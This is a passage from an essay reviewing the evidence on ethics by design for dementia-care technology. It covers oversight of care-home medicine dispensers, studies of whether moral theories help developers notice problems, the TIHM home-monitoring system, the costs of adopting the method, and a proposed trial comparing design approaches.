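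If the robot cannot be responsible, a care home may name a nurse as its overseer, but she may not have time to check all its decisions. Suppose one night nurse oversees 40 dispensers, one for each resident. Each dispenser makes five decisions a night, which take effect unless she stops them within ten minutes. If each decision takes three minutes to check, checking all 200 would take ten hours. If her other work leaves her two hours, she can check 40. The other 160 take effect because she was busy, and they may look the same in the log as the ones she approved.

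It would be unfair to blame her for a decision she did not know about, could not understand or had no time to stop. For those 160 decisions, the dispensers act alone, whatever is written in the manual. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Asking residents to oversee the system instead often does not solve the problem. Schicktanz and colleagues warn that in healthcare, the people who use such a system may be unable to monitor it or understand its outputs.

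People should be responsible for the decisions they made. The manufacturer should answer for choosing the ten minutes and what happens if nobody responds, the manager for having one nurse oversee 40 dispensers, and the nurse for the alerts she saw and dismissed. Responsibility is easier to trace in a rule-based system because an investigator can find out who wrote each rule. Nobody writes a learned system's behaviour in this way, so the company that sold it for use at a given level should answer for how it behaves at that level. Residents who helped design a product did not take on liability by agreeing to the ten minutes, because they were advising on what they wanted and could neither inspect the product nor withdraw it.

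A care home can check whether its staff really oversee the system by measuring the share of decisions that someone reviewed before they took effect. The law requires the home to assign competent staff, but that does not give them more time to review decisions. If the share is low, the home can employ more people, let the dispensers accept harmless refusals without asking, or require approval before a dispenser acts. Requiring approval is not always safer, because a missed heart tablet can do harm while the request sits unread. For such medicines, the home may reasonably let the system call for help without approval. It should tell residents that it does this and name the manager who made that choice, rather than the night nurse, as the person responsible for it.

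## Whether these approaches change the products, and at what cost

If a manufacturer tells a care home that it used ethics by design to develop its medicine dispenser, the manager might reasonably ask what difference this made. Ethics by design may have helped the developers notice more ethical problems, led them to change the dispenser, or left its users better off. But a team can notice a problem without changing the design, or change the design without helping anybody. Most of the evidence is about whether developers notice more problems.

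### How often developers considered ethics

*Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies* (Berridge, Demiris and Kaye, 2021) cites a systematic review which found that developers had built 67% of dementia care technologies without explicitly considering any ethical principle. According to a related inventory of 539 such devices, developers took a user-centred approach to only about 40%. Developers who did discuss ethics wrote mostly about autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, and less about privacy and fair access.

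The 67% figure is based on what developers wrote down. A team may have argued about privacy for weeks and then published a paper on sensor accuracy, or added a paragraph on autonomy to satisfy a journal. The reviewers suggested that neglect of ethics might partly explain why so few of these devices reach patients. This is plausible, but devices also fail because they cost too much or break, and counting how often developers neglected ethics can't separate these causes. The review also predates assistants built on large language models, so its figure may not hold for the products of 2026.

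### Moral theories as prompts

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested whether moral theories help people notice more. Their 71 participants were master's students of information systems in Vienna. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, in 18 teams, on a telemedicine service a start-up was developing.

The students first drew up a product roadmap, the plan of future features that many companies use, by considering new technology, competitors and users' needs. Some weeks later, after six hours of ethics teaching, they reviewed the same product using the three kinds of question in IEEE 7000, which cover harms and benefits (utilitarianism), character (virtue ethics) and principles (duty ethics). They proposed features in response. The researchers counted an idea from the second task only if the same student or team had not already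 raised it in the first.

| Average per student or team | Roadmap | New in the ethical task |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Ideas involving a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Classes of value covered, such as social or technical | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The ideas from the ethical task were also less predictable. About 70% of the participants working on a product shared the average roadmap idea, compared with 40% for the average idea from the ethical task. Some of the new ideas would be hard to get from a list of features. For example, Bednar and Spiekermann ask whether patients who can always reach a doctor online will become impatient, and what will happen to a child's courage when the talking bear is not there.

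The zero in the first row may mainly reflect what the students were asked, since the utilitarian task asked about harm and the roadmap task did not. Asking "whom could this hurt?" might have produced many of the same answers without any moral theory. The students also did the ethical task second, when they already knew the product, and went through it three times instead of once. Removing repeated ideas prevents double counting but does not remove these advantages. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they did not randomise the order and ask readers to interpret the comparison cautiously. Spiekermann also has a stake in the result because she developed value-based engineering, the method that supplied the students' prompts and informed the IEEE 7000 process.

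The study's results also can't be used to rank the theories. Utilitarianism produced 9.3 value ideas on average, virtue ethics 5.9 and duty ethics 2.5, but the students used them in that order, and each theory's count included only ideas that the earlier ones had missed. Even with all three theories, only 1.1% of the value ideas in the ethical task concerned the environment.

An idea can be original without being important. Tactfulness scored as highly original in the study because fewer than a tenth of the participants thought of it. A team designing a pill dispenser for people with dementia would do more good by catching an obvious problem, such as a reminder that keeps sounding after the patient has taken her tablet.

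The study shows fairly convincingly that a team asked to think about ethics will notice things that a feature plan leaves out. But it did not compare using moral theories with using a fixed list like SIENNA's or talking with patients, so it gives no reason to prefer one approach over another.

### Changed designs and better-off users

Evidence that these approaches change designs comes mostly from single projects. Bednar and Spiekermann analysed the features students proposed for a start-up's telemedicine service, but did not follow what the start-up then did with the service. Kolyakov and colleagues' checking tool and the simulation of the care-home watch both exposed faults, though another method might have found them too.

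Some evidence about the effects on users comes from TIHM (Technology Integrated Healthcare Management), a British system that monitors people with dementia at home. Sensors record movement, appliance use and physiological readings, and software alerts a clinical team to signs of problems such as a urinary infection. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a service based on the system reached more than 600 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. *Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* (Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi, 2022) describes how the developers tried to build ethical principles into the system, and reports that participants in a clinical study had significantly fewer neuropsychiatric symptoms and were highly satisfied throughout.

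This is encouraging for TIHM, but it is weak evidence about ethics by design. The improvement might come from the sensors, earlier treatment or regular contact with a clinical team, and a less carefully designed system might have achieved it too. Nilforooshan and Barnaghi have also published on the system's development and trial, so they are not independent evaluators. Hine and colleagues point out that clinical measures may miss what matters most to people with dementia and their carers. For example, a service could reduce hospital admissions while what bothers its users most is that their daughters visit less.

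None of these studies applies two of the approaches to the same product and compares the results, so they can't show that participation, say, produces better devices than a list of requirements.

### What the work costs a team

Jansen and colleagues list the expenses and difficulties of adopting ethics by design, based on their own discussions and earlier work on the method. Developers need training, and some dislike what they see as "muddy" topics or do not think ethics is part of their job. The company may need extra roles, review meetings and an ethics officer, and there might not be enough such officers if many companies wanted them. It may also have to replace its version control system, the software that tracks changes to a program, if the system cannot accommodate the new checks.

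Jansen and colleagues expect resistance, because parts of the work become more onerous and companies fear losing their best programmers to competitors. They recommend letting those programmers lead the changes instead of imposing them from above. This could work well, although programmers who find the reviews tiresome may use that role to shorten them. Limited time is also an obstacle, even for willing people. Two training courses on the method in October 2021 attracted 140 registrations, but only 70 people attended.

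The method's supporters reply that early attention to ethics saves money by preventing expensive mistakes. Jansen and colleagues want training materials to include this argument, but they give no figures for the costs or the savings. The argument probably holds for a fault that would force a company to recall its product. It is weaker for a watch that embarrasses its wearer in small ways, since the harm falls on the wearer and the company may never hear about it.

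Short-term research funding makes the problem worse. An expert interviewed for *Empowerment in structures* complained that projects are too short to go beyond designing and developing a technology. Funding ends before anyone can study how people use the technology or how care homes have to change their routines. It is therefore much harder for researchers to find out whether residents were better off two years later than to count the ideas produced at a workshop.

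Participation also burdens the participants. One of the experts sympathised with nurses who wonder why they are "now" supposed to do ethics and develop technologies on top of their work. A project that does not pay for a replacement on the ward will mostly hear from nurses with time to spare. Research can also burden its subjects. One expert said that collecting the necessary data could mean inflicting pain on people under controlled conditions. An ethicist on the team can ask whether the data justify the pain, but cannot make collecting them painless.

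### What designers can settle in a monitored home

Hine and colleagues separate the problems that a design team can deal with in advance from those that arise only in daily care. Their account of TIHM suggests that many problems have a part of each kind:

| Problem | What designers can do | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| The software is wrong about an illness | Send the alert to clinical staff, who may suggest a visit to the doctor, instead of triggering treatment | Someone has to be on duty to assess the alert |
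| People feel watched at home | Use movement sensors and smart plugs instead of cameras | People may forget the sensors, and then hardly know what they are consenting to |
| Personal data leave the house | Process the data at home and send on only combined results | A husband and wife still have little privacy from each other |
| The system learned from unrepresentative volunteers | Set alert thresholds for each person | Each new service has to check that the system suits its own population |

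The dilemma in the second row is that regular reminders of the sensors would keep consent ongoing but also make people more conscious of being watched. A designer can choose how often the reminders appear, but how they feel will depend on the person and may change as their dementia progresses.

Alert thresholds are the clearest example of a choice that design alone cannot settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service monitors 600 people, six of whom get a urinary infection in a given week. A sensitive setting detects five of the six infections but also raises false alarms for 5% of the other people, which makes about 35 alerts. If each alert takes a nurse 20 minutes, the total is nearly 12 hours. A stricter setting detects three infections but raises false alarms for only 1% of the others, so its nine alerts take three hours. Designers can offer both settings, but whether the service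 has time to find the two extra infections depends on how many nurses it employs.

The 21 North American experts whom Berridge and colleagues surveyed recommended reducing the risks through technical choices, user control and limits on the use of data. They also recommended measures beyond the device, namely informed consent and teaching people what the technology does. One of the systems they considered lets a caregiver switch on a webcam and "enter" the room. A designer can prevent sudden intrusions by requiring the person at home to accept each call, but it is much harder to prevent a son from studying his mother's sleep data and scolding her for going to bed late, or asking who was there.

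Sometimes the purpose of the system is in question. TIHM aims to let people stay at home for longer, but Hine and colleagues note that not everybody wants this and that wishes change. A lonely man might prefer to move into a care home for company, and a better sensor would only make it easier for other people to postpone that decision.

### Nurses, payment and internet access

Much of what remains depends on decisions that design teams don't make. *Empowerment in structures* draws on interviews conducted in 2020 and 2021 with 20 experts in technology, healthcare and nursing policy in Germany. The interviewees thought that few nurses understood digital technology thoroughly and that nurses lacked the time to learn. Even an excellent screen showing why a watch sent an alert is little use to a nurse who has not had time to learn how to open it.

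It was also unclear who should pay. One expert criticised German long-term care insurers for supporting pilot projects but hesitating to add the devices to the list of aids they finance. Another said that tenants welcome smart equipment in their flats until it raises the rent. *Empowerment in structures* adds that several studies name high cost as a barrier without giving any prices. If families have to pay themselves, even a device carefully designed to be fair will go mainly to people who can afford it.

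Some care homes did not have adequate Wi-Fi, and many rural areas, where a larger share of the population is old, lacked fast broadband. Connections may have improved since the interviews, but a system that depends on a stable connection can still fail without one. Designers can only partly compensate, for example by making a fall alarm also work over the ordinary telephone network.

Design can still help within these limits. A team that knows one nurse covers the whole night can build a device that sends fewer, clearer alerts. The team should also tell the buyer how much staff time the device requires, because a home that cannot provide that time will not be using the device under the conditions the team tested.

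### A trial that would compare the approaches

A convincing trial would have to compare approaches, not just one team that used ethics with another that didn't. It would also have to separate the way a team decides on values from what the device does. Suppose that 30 small teams each develop software for the same home-monitoring kit, and that chance assigns six teams to each condition:

| Condition | How the team works out which values matter | What the device does |
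|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks itself whom the product could hurt | Follows fixed settings |
| 2 | Works through a fixed list of requirements | Follows fixed settings |
| 3 | Works through a fixed list of requirements | Learns each user's priorities within set limits |
| 4 | Designs with people with dementia, relatives and nurses | Follows fixed settings |
| 5 | Designs with people with dementia, relatives and nurses | Learns each user's priorities within set limits |

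All the teams would get the same budget, including what they pay participants, and would have to meet the same legal and safety requirements. Otherwise an approach might do better only because it had more money. Teams in the first condition would serve as the control group that Bednar and Spiekermann's study lacked. If they did as well as the others, developers could skip much of the procedure that the other approaches require.

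Chance would then assign 20 households to each team's product, 600 in all, about as many people as the TIHM service reached. Several teams per condition are essential, because with only one, a brilliant programmer could make her team's approach look good. People who use the same product also tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of people with unrelated products. A standard formula estimates how much less:

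> effective number = number of users ÷ (1 + (users per product − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between users of the same product is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. To compare lists with participation, the researchers would combine conditions 2 and 3 and compare them with conditions 4 and 5 combined. Each side would have 240 users, equivalent to about 83 independent users. Around 64 per side are usually enough for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, a difference of half a standard deviation. The trial could miss smaller effects. The same 480 users could also be used to compare fixed settings with learning.

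The researchers should measure each outcome separately. To measure the problems noticed, assessors who do not know a team's experimental condition could rate the seriousness of each problem in its records, so that ten trivial worries do not outweigh one dangerous fault. To measure changes to the design, every team would submit an initial specification before starting its ethical work. Testers would then put the finished devices through the same situations, such as a fall, a refusal or a visitor, and record how far each team had departed from its initial specification.

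The choice of measure can decide which approach appears to serve users best. Counting only falls gives an unfair advantage to an approach that puts safety first, while a questionnaire about privacy favours one that puts privacy first. Before getting a device, each person could therefore name the two or three things in daily life that matter most to them, and an assessor could later judge whether these had improved. The researchers would also record injuries, missed emergencies, distress, how often people switched the device off, and how much time relatives and staff spent on it.

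Follow-up should last at least a year, with measurements after one, six and twelve months. A learning device needs time to learn, the novelty wears off, and dementia may change what a person wants or can say. A shorter check after two years would show which devices were still in use. Ideally, the trial would run in two monitoring services, one with more staff than the other. If a better design helped users only where somebody answered the alerts promptly, the service with fewer staff should probably spend its money on nurses before better-designed devices.

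Such a trial would be expensive. If each team had three developers working for three months, the software alone would take 270 person-months. A university could start much more cheaply by repeating the Vienna study with an assistive device and randomly dividing the students into four groups. One group would use the moral theories, another a fixed list, and a third the plain question about harm. The fourth would spend the same number of hours talking to people who might use the device. This would still measure only what people notice, but it would show within a semester whether the theories help students notice more than the plain question does.
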